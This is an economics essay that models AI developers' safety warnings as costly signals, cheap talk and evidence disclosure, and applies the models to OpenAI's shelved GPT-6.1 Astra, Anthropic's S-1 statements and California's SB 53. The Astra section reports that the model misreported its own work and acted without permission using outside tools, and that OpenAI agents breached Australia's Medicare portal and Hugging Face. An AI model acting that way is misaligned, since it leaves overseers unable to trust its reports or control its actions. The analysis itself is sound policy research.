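In 1973, Michael Spence worked out when job applicants can use education to show their ability. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe are able and 1 to everyone else. A year of study takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for an able worker and 1 for a less able worker. If employers treat a year and a half of study as proof of ability, an able worker enrolls because the raise of 1 outweighs the effort of 0.75, while a less able worker doesn't because the effort would be 1.5. Employers can then identify able workers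 by their education, even if the course taught them nothing.

If the course cost everyone 0.75, everyone would enroll, and if it cost everyone 1.5, nobody would. Employers would learn nothing in either case. When being believed is worth the same to every sender, a costly action separates true claims from false ones only if

cost if the claim is true < value of being believed < cost if the claim is false

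The same test applies to a developer that calls its finished model dangerous and delays the release. Suppose the delay loses 14 in revenue, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would also create an expected liability of 8, so the delay costs only 6. Being believed is worth 10, perhaps because the regulator then adopts rules that the developer wants. A developer with a dangerous model therefore gains 4 by delaying, while a developer with a safe model would lose 4. Only developers with dangerous models delay, so a regulator that sees a delay can believe the warning.

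The liability makes this delay informative. If the law shielded developers from all claims, delay would cost 14 for dangerous and safe models alike, and no developer would choose it. With these numbers, a developer with a dangerous model will delay only if expected liability is above 4. A regulator therefore needs to estimate both how much revenue a company gave up by delaying and how much it would have lost by releasing a model as dangerous as it describes.

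### When scarcity is good marketing

Delay can also attract customers. Suppose it brings any developer publicity worth 5. The net cost of delay then falls from 6 to 1 if the model is dangerous, and from 14 to 9 if it is safe. Since 9 is less than the 10 gained from being believed, a developer with a safe model now delays too, as long as the regulator believes every delay. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, so the regulator can no longer infer from a delay whether the model is dangerous. This example formalizes the objection that scarcity is marketing, which critics have raised about Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

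| Value of publicity | Net cost of delay if dangerous | Net cost of delay if safe | Who delays if the regulator believes every delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 | Only developers with dangerous models |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | Only developers with dangerous models |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | All developers |
| 15 | −9 | −1 | All developers, even if nobody believes them |

For the objection to work, a critic has to show that the attention a delay brought was valuable enough to change the developer's incentives. In this example, a developer with a safe model will imitate one with a dangerous model only if the publicity is worth more than 4. Delay benefits the developer regardless of what the regulator believes only if the publicity is worth more than 14.

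Between those two figures, the regulator's skepticism limits the imitation. Take the earlier case, in which 20% of models are dangerous, a precaution costs 1 and unguarded danger costs 3, and suppose the developer gains its 10 only if the regulator takes the precaution. With publicity worth 5, there is an equilibrium in which half of the developers with safe models delay. A delay then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of danger to one third, at which the regulator is indifferent between taking the precaution and not taking it. It takes the precaution after 90% of delays, which gives a developer with a safe model an expected gain of 9, equal to the net cost of its delay. Delays still carry information, but the regulator's expected loss is 0.60, the same as if it ignored them.

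The regulator can do better if it can estimate the publicity gain, for instance from new sign-ups or the company's share price. If the publicity comes from the announcement and doesn't grow with the length of the delay, the regulator can insist on a delay 10% longer. The net cost then rises to 1.6 for a dangerous model and 10.4 for a safe one, which restores the separation.

The regulator needs only a rough estimate of what the publicity is worth. Suppose it knows only that the value is between 0 and 8. With a delay 40% longer than the original, a developer loses 8.4 if its model is dangerous and 19.6 if it is safe, before counting publicity. A developer with a dangerous model is willing to delay even without publicity, since 8.4 is less than 10. A developer with a safe model is unwilling even if the publicity is worth 8, since it would still lose 11.6. The longer delay makes the warning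 reliable, but everyone who would have benefited from the model waits longer, and developers whose warnings are true lose more.

### Openly wasted money

Some sacrifices, such as giving a large sum to charity or deleting an unrelated product, cost every sender the same. Economists call this "burning money". It can still be informative if senders whose claims are true care more about being believed than senders whose claims are false.

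Suppose a developer gains 10 from having its warning believed if its model is dangerous, but only 6 if the model is safe, because needless restrictions would hurt its sales. It would then burn 8 to be believed only if the model were dangerous. An alarmist gains the same amount either way, so it has no more reason to burn money when its warning is true than when it is false.

Austen-Smith and Banks added burned money to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model in 2000. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, confirms that the combined model has an equilibrium where the receiver learns the state exactly. In the version with quadratic losses, a sender with bias b burns 2b times the danger level it claims. If the sender slightly exaggerates the danger, its benefit from the receiver's response rises at a rate of 2b per unit of exaggeration, but the amount it burns rises at the same rate,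 so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

This precision leaves the sender much worse off. With a bias of 0.1, the sender burns 0.1 on average, measured in the same units as its losses, and its total expected loss is 0.11. Its loss was 0.041 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium and would be only 0.093 if the receiver ignored it completely. The receiver's loss falls from 0.031 to zero. A regulator may therefore want developers to prove their claims by burning money even when the developers would rather be ignored.

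Burned money can also make alarms more precise than reassurances, the reverse of the pattern in cheap talk. With the same bias, developers whose models have a danger level below 0.3 can all send the same free message. Developers whose models are above 0.3 burn between about 0.05 and 0.19, depending on the danger level, and so reveal it exactly. Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that a range in which senders reveal the exact level can always be added at the top of the scale without losing any free messages. Kartik found an error in their proof and showed that such a range can always be added if the sender gives up one free message.

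These equilibria require sums comparable to what is at stake. Kartik proved that as the maximum amount of money a sender can burn shrinks toward zero, every equilibrium approaches one of pure cheap talk. A small donation attached to a warning therefore adds almost no information.

### Four kinds of cost

Costs also differ in when the sender bears them and whether their size depends on later events. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied a fourfold classification of these costs to AI. In one of its examples, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The report treated the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic did not want to speed up an AI race.

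In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same classification, which they trace to a 2021 paper by Quek. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The table's examples apply the four kinds to an AI developer.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether the amount depends on later events | Example |
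|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Deleting a finished model |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, the sender may recover part of it | Building a containment facility that pays off only if the model is dangerous |
| Installment | Later | No | Monitoring every use of the model |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Pledging not to release the model, with a penalty for doing so |

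A sunk cost that is the same for every sender works like burned money. Deleting a finished model may be a more credible warning, because a developer gives up more profit by deleting a safe model than by deleting one that would have brought lawsuits.

A signal with the same upfront cost for every sender can still separate true claims from false ones if senders recover more of that cost when the claim is true. Suppose a containment facility costs 14 and, if the model is dangerous, prevents accidents with an expected cost of 8. The net cost is 6 for a dangerous model and 14 for a safe one, as in the delay example. But if the facility also protects trade secrets worth 5 to any developer, the net cost for a safe model falls to 9 and the signal fails, for the same reason as with publicity.

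With installment costs, the receiver has to renew its trust only as each payment is made. Suppose monitoring has a net cost of 1.5 a quarter if the model is dangerous, because it prevents some accidents, and 3 if the model is safe. Being believed is worth 2.5 a quarter, or 10 a year. If the regulator trusts the developer for a whole year after the first payment, a developer with a safe model can pay 3, stop monitoring and still collect 10. If the regulator reviews its trust every quarter, each payment of 3 brings only 2.5 in return, so a developer with a safe model never starts monitoring.

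Tying hands costs an honest sender less than other kinds of costly signal, because an honest sender never incurs the penalty. Suppose a developer pledges to keep its model off the market for as long as in the delay example, which costs 6 if the model is dangerous and 14 if it is safe. A developer with a safe model might make the pledge, gain 10 from being believed and then release the model anyway. Only a penalty above 10 deters this. Public promises often rely on embarrassment instead, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries if the United States seemed to benefit. Shareholders may be just as forgiving of a company that profits from breaking a safety pledge.

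Two further problems get worse as AI becomes more powerful. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters today may be too small once powerful AI has greatly raised the gains from breaking a promise. In the pledge example, a penalty of 12 is enough when being believed is worth 10, but not if being believed is later worth 15. They therefore expect it to be hard to separate restrained governments from aggressive ones using costs that only convey information. An aggressive government could pay such a cost and wait until it was strong enough to attack.

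The type shift problem is that a sender's aims can change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. This matters more for promises than for warnings. If a developer delays a release because its tests found a danger, a later change of management doesn't alter what the delay revealed about the tests, though the new managers could still release the model.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

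OpenAI provided a real case on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* and called the decision a rare example of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was also less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

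Jain's comparison alone proves little, because OpenAI was withholding the new model while selling its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The evidence has to come from OpenAI's decision not to release the new model.

OpenAI gave up whatever a more capable model would have earned, and it risked losing customers to rivals. Several circumstances made the sacrifice smaller than it looks:

- OpenAI had other new products to sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to September 3, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models followed the week before the cancellation.
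- It was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity.
- It kept part of its investment. According to Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research.
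- The gap was short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*.

A shortage of computing power weakens the signal in the same way as publicity. If OpenAI couldn't have served many new customers, it would have lost little by withholding even a sound model. In the delay example, cutting the lost revenue from 14 to 9 has the same effect as adding publicity worth 5.

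OpenAI also had political and financial reasons to look careful. The announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), and a week after OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Altman had recently joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. OpenAI could value that confidence, a benefit of being believed, whether or not this model was dangerous. It may have been especially valuable because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock listings, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*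 (2026) reported in August.

Publicity is a less convincing motive here. Withholding a model because it is too good at hacking advertises the model's power, but OpenAI admitted that its model misreported its own work, a fault that could make customers wary of its other products.

Earlier incidents gave OpenAI a reason to hold back a model that really was unsafe. Stanciuc reports that one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June. In July, its agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A further incident caused by a model known to exceed its instructions would probably have been more damaging in court and in Washington. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from releasing an unsafe model, but not from releasing a sound one, which makes the shelving stronger evidence that the model was unsafe.

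How much a regulator can infer from a shelved model depends on which possibilities it is comparing. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI would shelve 90% of models that could cause a catastrophe, 70% of models that were merely unreliable and 5% of sound ones. A potentially catastrophic model is then 18 times as likely to be shelved as a sound one, but only about 1.3 times as likely as an unreliable one. Shelving is therefore good evidence that the tests went badly, since OpenAI would have little reason to sacrifice a sound model when it could show caution more cheaply. But it is weak evidence of catastrophic danger, because a company would also withhold a model that annoyed its customers and exposed it to lawsuits.

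OpenAI's other safety measures impose different kinds of cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. This is an installment cost, which is greater when computing power is scarce. But the monitoring also helps OpenAI avoid another breach, and outsiders can't easily see whether the company keeps bearing the cost.

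## Penalties for misstatement

A developer can put something at risk just by making a claim if lying brings a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Kartik gives several reasons a speaker might avoid lying: an auditor may catch and punish the error, falsifying numbers takes work, and people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them.

### How much the sender overstates

Let m be the danger level a developer claims. As before, the developer loses (a − t − b)² when the receiver's response a differs from t + b, the response the developer wants. It now also loses k(m − t)² for misreporting, where k is the severity of the penalty. We assume for now that the scale has no top or bottom, so the developer can always claim a higher level.

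If the receiver expects every claim to be inflated by c, it responds at m − c. The developer then chooses m to minimize

(m − c − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

Raising the claim slightly changes the first term at a rate of 2(m − c − t − b) and the second at a rate of 2k(m − t). At the best claim, these two rates add up to zero. In equilibrium the receiver's expectation is correct, so m = t + c, and the condition becomes −b + kc = 0. The inflation is therefore

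c = b/k

With a bias of 0.1 and k = 0.5, the developer overstates by 0.2. It claims 0.7 for a model at 0.5, and the receiver subtracts 0.2 and responds at 0.5. The exaggeration deceives nobody, but the developer can't drop it, because the receiver would take an honest claim of 0.5 to mean 0.3. In cheap talk, exaggeration leads to discounting, which leads to more exaggeration, without end. Here the exaggeration stops at 0.2, where the added penalty for exaggerating slightly more would equal the added benefit.

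The developer's penalty is k × (b/k)² = b²/k, or 0.02 in this example. A lower penalty rate therefore increases the total penalty. Halving k to 0.25 doubles the inflation to 0.4 and the penalty to 0.04.

### Why the strongest claims bunch together

Real scales of danger have a top, since a developer that has said its model could kill everyone can't make a stronger claim. Kartik proves that on such a scale the receiver can never learn the exact danger in every case, however severe the penalty for misstatement. Each developer has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from developers with slightly safer models, and near the top there aren't enough higher claims left for all of them to do so.

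On the 0-to-1 scale, with the same bias of 0.1 and k = 0.5, Kartik's equations imply that a developer with a harmless model tells the truth. A developer overstates the danger by 0.14 when it is 0.1 and by 0.19 when it is 0.5. Below about 0.76, each level of danger leads to a different claim, so the receiver can work out the exact danger. Above 0.76, all developers claim 1, and the receiver responds at 0.88. A developer at the boundary could claim 0.96 and get a response of 0.76. It would face a larger penalty for claiming 1, but the response of 0.88 is much closer to the 0.86 it wants.

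| Penalty rate k, with a bias of 0.1 | Receiver learns the exact state up to | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss, including the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | Nowhere | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.0045 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |

Both sides do better with these penalties than with cheap talk. Burning money also gives the receiver precise information, but it raises the sender's loss to 0.11.

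Penalties can also make a strongly biased developer's claims informative. With a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys nothing, but if a penalty with k = 0.5 is added, the receiver learns the state exactly whenever it is below 0.38, and its expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.020. In this version of the model, claims carry some information whenever the bias is below k + 1/4.

### Listeners who believe everything

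Credulous listeners can restrain a sender much as a penalty does. Suppose a share q of listeners take every claim literally and the rest correct for inflation. The developer doesn't want the credulous listeners to overreact by more than its bias, b, so it balances its effects on the two groups. On a scale with no top or bottom, the same algebra gives an inflation of b/q.

With a bias of 0.1 and a third of listeners credulous, the developer overstates by 0.3. Skeptical listeners subtract 0.3 and respond correctly. Credulous ones respond 0.3 too strongly, which is 0.2 more than even the developer wants. If only a tenth are credulous, the overstatement rises to 1. The average response is 0.1 too strong in both cases, but in the second a smaller group is misled much more. The small investors who took analysts' recommendations literally may have kept the analysts' exaggeration finite in the same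 way, at their own expense.

In a 2007 study of credulous listeners, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani proved that if the scale has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium that reveals every state, however small the penalty for lying. The bunching in Kartik's later model, where speakers in different states make the same claim, occurs because claims have an upper limit.

### When the penalty is tiny

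Formal reports usually come with informal remarks that carry no penalty. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a sender who uses both. With a bias of 0.1 and k below 0.0075, every developer can make the maximum formal claim while its informal remarks distinguish models below 0.3 from the rest, as in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Regulators may therefore learn something from informal remarks even when every company issues the same formal warning.

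In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) finds a much sharper effect under different assumptions. Claims have no upper limit, and the penalty depends on how far the sender's claim departs from a private benchmark, such as the score from its own internal test, rather than from the truth. With no penalty, the sender can convey only coarse categories, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. With any penalty, however small, an equilibrium can exist that conveys much more, and as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the receiver's response approaches the one it would choose if it knew the state.

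To achieve this precision, the sender inflates its claims and incurs penalties for doing so. With the uniform scale and quadratic losses used here, Bertomeu's formula implies that the expected penalty approaches b, or 0.1 in the running example, as the rate falls to zero. The sender would burn the same amount to reveal the state exactly. The result also assumes that the receiver's responses stay close to those it would give if the benchmark contained no random error.

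Severe penalties can reduce information in this model, because they keep the sender's statement close to its benchmark even when the benchmark is wrong. Suppose danger levels and test errors follow bell curves, and the typical error is half as large as the typical spread in danger between models. With k = 0.1, the receiver is left with 0.2% of its original uncertainty, measured as variance. With k = 2 it is left with 11%, and the share approaches 20% as k grows without limit. A rule that severely punishes developers for departing from their internal scores therefore makes their statements little more accurate than those scores.

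Kartik's model probably fits verbal warnings of catastrophe better than Bertomeu's, because there is a limit to how severe such a warning can be. Bertomeu's suits a number with no obvious ceiling, such as how many times faster AI has made a company's research.

### Anthropic's statements to investors

Anthropic made a claim of that kind in its S-1. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or omitted one it needed. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the purchase price, so a more damaging misstatement tends to cost more, roughly as in the lying-cost model. The sums can be large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion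 in total.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of what Anthropic told investors about AI speeding up its research. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

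Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The disclosure therefore appeared in the document where omitting it carried the greatest legal risk, as one would expect if concern about liability prompted it. But METR had published its review of Anthropic's risk report on November 5, and the company may have had new data, so liability isn't the only possible explanation for the change.

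This statement is unusual because investors could take it as either a danger or a selling point. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Buyers of the company's shares could sue over a false claim if it exaggerated the acceleration, or over an undisclosed risk if it concealed the acceleration. Liability therefore gives Anthropic some reason to avoid both errors.

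Penalties deter misstatement less for forecasts than for facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead by omitting facts about its basis. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts from METR's broader assessment. Outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had misstated its expectations, which lowers the effective k.

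Careful wording can also avoid a penalty. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration suggested by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Kartik's extension of the model to vague claims, the sender faces no penalty as long as the truth lies within the stated range, as 1.97 does here. A reader who suspects a company of playing down the acceleration should therefore assume a figure near the top of the range.

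### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

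Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, which apply to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying and traded away liability provisions. Anthropic and its shareholders hoped to raise more than 50,000 times the maximum fine for a violation from the share sale.

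If penalties are capped, a developer whose misstatement is serious enough to draw the maximum fine pays no more for a larger misstatement. Bertomeu cites Caskey (2026), who found that when penalties are capped, communication may shrink to two messages under some conditions.

A developer that misleads the public may face more than this fine. California sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Legal fees and lost business from such a case could easily exceed $1 million, even if OpenAI won.

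### Overstating and understating

SB 53 bans exaggerating danger as well as concealing it. An accident can expose a developer that called a dangerous model safe, but false alarms about AI are hard to recognize. Securities law is also less likely to punish exaggerated danger than concealed danger, because a buyer who paid less for shares after an exaggerated warning usually has no loss to sue over, unless the warning was also a boast.

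Suppose that 30% of understatements are detected but only 2% of overstatements are, and the fine is the same for both. The expected penalty is then 15 times as high for understating, so if k is 0.5 for understatements, it is about 0.03 for overstatements. A developer with a bias of −0.1 faces the higher expected penalty, and the receiver can work out the exact state of any model whose state is above 0.24. If the bias is +0.1, the lower penalty applies, and the receiver can learn the exact state of at most the safest 15% of models. Such penalties make reassurances more trustworthy but do little to restrain exaggerated warnings.

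Penalties that fall more heavily on understatement than on overstatement can also push an unbiased developer to warn too much. Suppose the developer knows only that its model's danger lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. If each unit of understatement is penalized nine times as heavily as a unit of overstatement, the developer minimizes its expected penalty by claiming 0.58, which has a 90% chance of being at or above the truth. That is 0.08 above the expected danger of 0.5. A receiver who knows about the unequal penalties can subtract the difference, but one who doesn't will take the developer's legal caution as evidence of greater danger.

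Risk sections in share offerings probably contain a good deal of this caution. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page S-1 and 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400 words, so length alone is weak evidence of danger. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's discussion of existential risk was brief.

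## Checkable evidence and the meaning of silence

A developer can sometimes support a warning with evidence that outsiders can check, such as a working attack written by its model. Because the developer can also withhold such evidence, listeners have to interpret what it leaves out.

### Why everything should come out

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can't lie, but may say nothing or make a vague claim such as "at least six". If the box had held seven, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. They take silence to mean the box is empty. A seller who expects this does best to state the true number.

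Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose minimisers can prove exactly where their models lie on the 0-to-1 danger scale. If the regulator treats every silent developer's model as a 0.5, the average for all models, developers with models below 0.5 will show their evidence. The silent models then average 0.75, so the regulator raises its response to 0.75, and developers between 0.5 and 0.75 show their evidence too. After ten such rounds, only models above 0.999 are still hidden. With alarmists the process runs the other way, until the regulator takes silence to mean that the model is harmless. In both cases, the regulator ends up assuming whatever is worst for the silent developer.

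Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The game also has an equilibrium, much like babbling, in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports. Milgrom rejected it as unreasonable, because a buyer shown precise, relevant evidence would be foolish not to use it. Checkable evidence can therefore make even an alarmist's warnings informative.

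When evidence is checkable, the size of the sender's bias doesn't matter, provided that the receiver knows its direction. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti 2020) proves this for the quadratic losses that Crawford and Sobel used. With a known bias of 0.3, the receiver learns nothing from cheap talk but learns the exact state from checkable evidence.

Unraveling requires that the receiver can check the evidence, that the sender can show it at no cost, and that everyone knows the sender has it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that its model is the most dangerous yet is vague like the boast, while a claim that the model found a specific flaw in a specific program can be checked like the diamond's weight.

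### When the developer may have nothing to show

A developer can prove what a test found, but it usually can't prove that it has no results. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) showed how this protects company managers with bad news. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has no information, so some bad news stays hidden.

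Suppose the receiver again puts the chance of danger at 20%, and the developer has a 70% chance of holding conclusive evidence, whether the model is dangerous or safe. An alarmist developer shows evidence of danger and hides evidence of safety, so it is always silent when the model is safe. When the model is dangerous, the developer is silent only if it has no evidence, which happens 30% of the time. Its silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and lowers the receiver's estimate of the chance of danger to 7%.

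A minimiser, by contrast, is always silent about a dangerous model but silent about a safe one only 30% of the time, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and raises the probability of danger to 45%. This is above the one-in-three threshold from the earlier examples, so the silence is enough to justify the precaution.

| Suspected motive | Silent if dangerous | Silent if safe | Belief after silence | Receiver's expected loss |
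|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 30% | 100% | 7% | 0.32 |
| Minimiser | 100% | 30% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Aligned, shows whatever it has | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Alarmist or minimiser, equally likely | 65% | 65% | 20% | 0.46 |

All four expected losses are below 0.60, the expected loss of a receiver with no evidence. The alarmist is as useful to the receiver as the aligned developer, because the evidence the alarmist hides would only have confirmed the receiver's decision to do nothing.

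A developer's silence is more informative when the developer is more likely to hold evidence. If a minimiser has a 50% chance of holding conclusive evidence, its silence raises belief in the danger to one third. If the chance is 90%, its silence raises that belief to 71%.

Safety is probably harder to prove than danger, because one working attack shows that a model can carry it out, but no number of failed attempts shows that it can't. If conclusive evidence is available for 70% of dangerous models but only 20% of safe ones, a minimiser's silence raises the belief that its model is dangerous only to 24%, because most developers with safe models have nothing to show either. Grossman proposes warranties for qualities that nobody can check. A developer confident in its model could promise to pay for any harm it causes, and buyers would be suspicious of a developer that offered only partial cover.

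On the 0-to-1 scale, let q be the chance that a minimiser has no evidence. The minimiser shows its evidence if the danger is below a cutoff and hides it otherwise, and the receiver's response to silence must equal the cutoff. Jung and Kwon's condition, which Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) restate in *Random Disclosure Costs*, then gives

cutoff = 1/(1 + √q)

If there is a 30% chance that a developer has no evidence, a developer that has evidence hides every danger level above 0.65. Even if that chance is 1%, it hides those above 0.91. The formula for this cutoff is the same one that gave the ceiling on an aligned developer's exact reports, where q was the chance of alarmism. Developers without evidence make silence ambiguous, just as alarmists made the top message ambiguous.

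### When the motive is unknown

A receiver who can't tell whether a developer is an alarmist or a minimiser doesn't know what its silence means. If both types are equally likely, the two interpretations offset each other and the receiver's belief stays at 20%. In the earlier mixture of 50% honest developers, 30% alarmists and 20% minimisers, silence lowers the belief only to 18%.

Mezzetti finds that developers with moderate biases can exploit a receiver's uncertainty about which way they are biased, as they could in cheap talk. A developer whose model has a danger level of 0.4 and one whose model has a level of 0.6 may both want a response of 0.5, and both can truthfully say that the danger lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A receiver that thinks the two equally likely responds at 0.5. If the receiver knew that the developer leaned toward alarm, it would respond at 0.4, the lowest level consistent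 with the claim.

Mezzetti proves that senders never fully disclose their evidence when the direction of their bias is uncertain. This uncertainty could make cheap talk more informative, but it lets a sender with evidence be vague.

### When showing evidence is costly

Evidence can also stay hidden because showing it is expensive, as Verrecchia argued in 1983. Suppose that, for a minimiser, paying to prove its model's danger level is as bad as a 0.1 increase in the response. It then hides every level above 0.8, and the receiver responds to silence at 0.9, the average of the hidden levels. A developer at exactly 0.8 can lower the response by 0.1 by showing its evidence, which only just makes up for the expense.

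The same cost can stop developers from disclosing weak evidence at all. If their tests can only produce estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, the receiver will assume 0.5 when no developer discloses. Even the developer with the most reassuring estimate would gain only 0.1 by showing its results, which is too little to justify the cost.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat a lack of evidence as an infinite cost of showing it, which brings both explanations into one model. They also show that developers may disclose everything even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to a common belief. If the average danger above every level exceeds that level by more than the cost, a developer always gains by proving that it is not among the worst. This condition can hold when extreme dangers are common and the scale has no upper limit.

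In their model, the cost can vary between senders, and only the sender knows it. They examined forecasts by company managers, which included many disclosures of bad news that models with one fixed cost can't explain. Their estimates suggest that costs are high on average and differ widely between firms.

Evidence may also grow stale. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies senders who have observed a changing state exactly, but some more recently than others. When certification is costly, they certify fresh observations and withhold stale ones. Similarly, if a developer keeps training a model after testing it, the test result may no longer describe the model, so a regulator should be wary of undated results.

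Cost isn't the only obstacle to disclosure. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that outcomes across a broad class of disclosure games range from full disclosure to none. In one of its examples, a buyer can prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller sets a price. She may prefer not to, because the seller could then charge her the full amount.

### Evidence that is accurate but selected

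A true finding may be unrepresentative. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to see only some of a salesman's data, and shows that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favorable items. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favorable item shown. Suppose an alarmist runs ten tests and reports only three danger scores: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 0.8, but by the same reasoning the other seven scores can't be above 0.7. If those seven are spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, the average of all ten is only about 0.49.

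Selection can reverse what the evidence implies. Suppose each test independently gives an alarming result for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

| What the receiver sees | What it knows about the tests | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarming result | The developer ran only one test | 5 | 56% |
| One alarming result | An alarmist ran ten tests and picked it | 1.5 | 28% |
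| One alarming result and nine reassuring ones | The developer ran ten tests and showed them all | 0.03 | 0.6% |

An alarmist with ten tests finds at least one alarming result for nearly every dangerous model and for 65% of safe ones. If the alarmist reports only that result, a receiver who treats it as the only test will take the precaution, although the full record might be strong evidence that the model is safe. Checking the reported result doesn't prevent this mistake, because the result is genuine.

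The receiver therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran. In *Strategic Argumentation*, a decision maker doesn't know how many arguments an expert has. The expert may be honest and reveal them all, or may be a persuader who hides some. A persuader with three favorable arguments and seven unfavorable ones can present the three as if it had no others. A developer could remove this doubt by publishing a full list of its tests, if outsiders could confirm that the list was complete. Even then, the developer would have chosen which tests to run.

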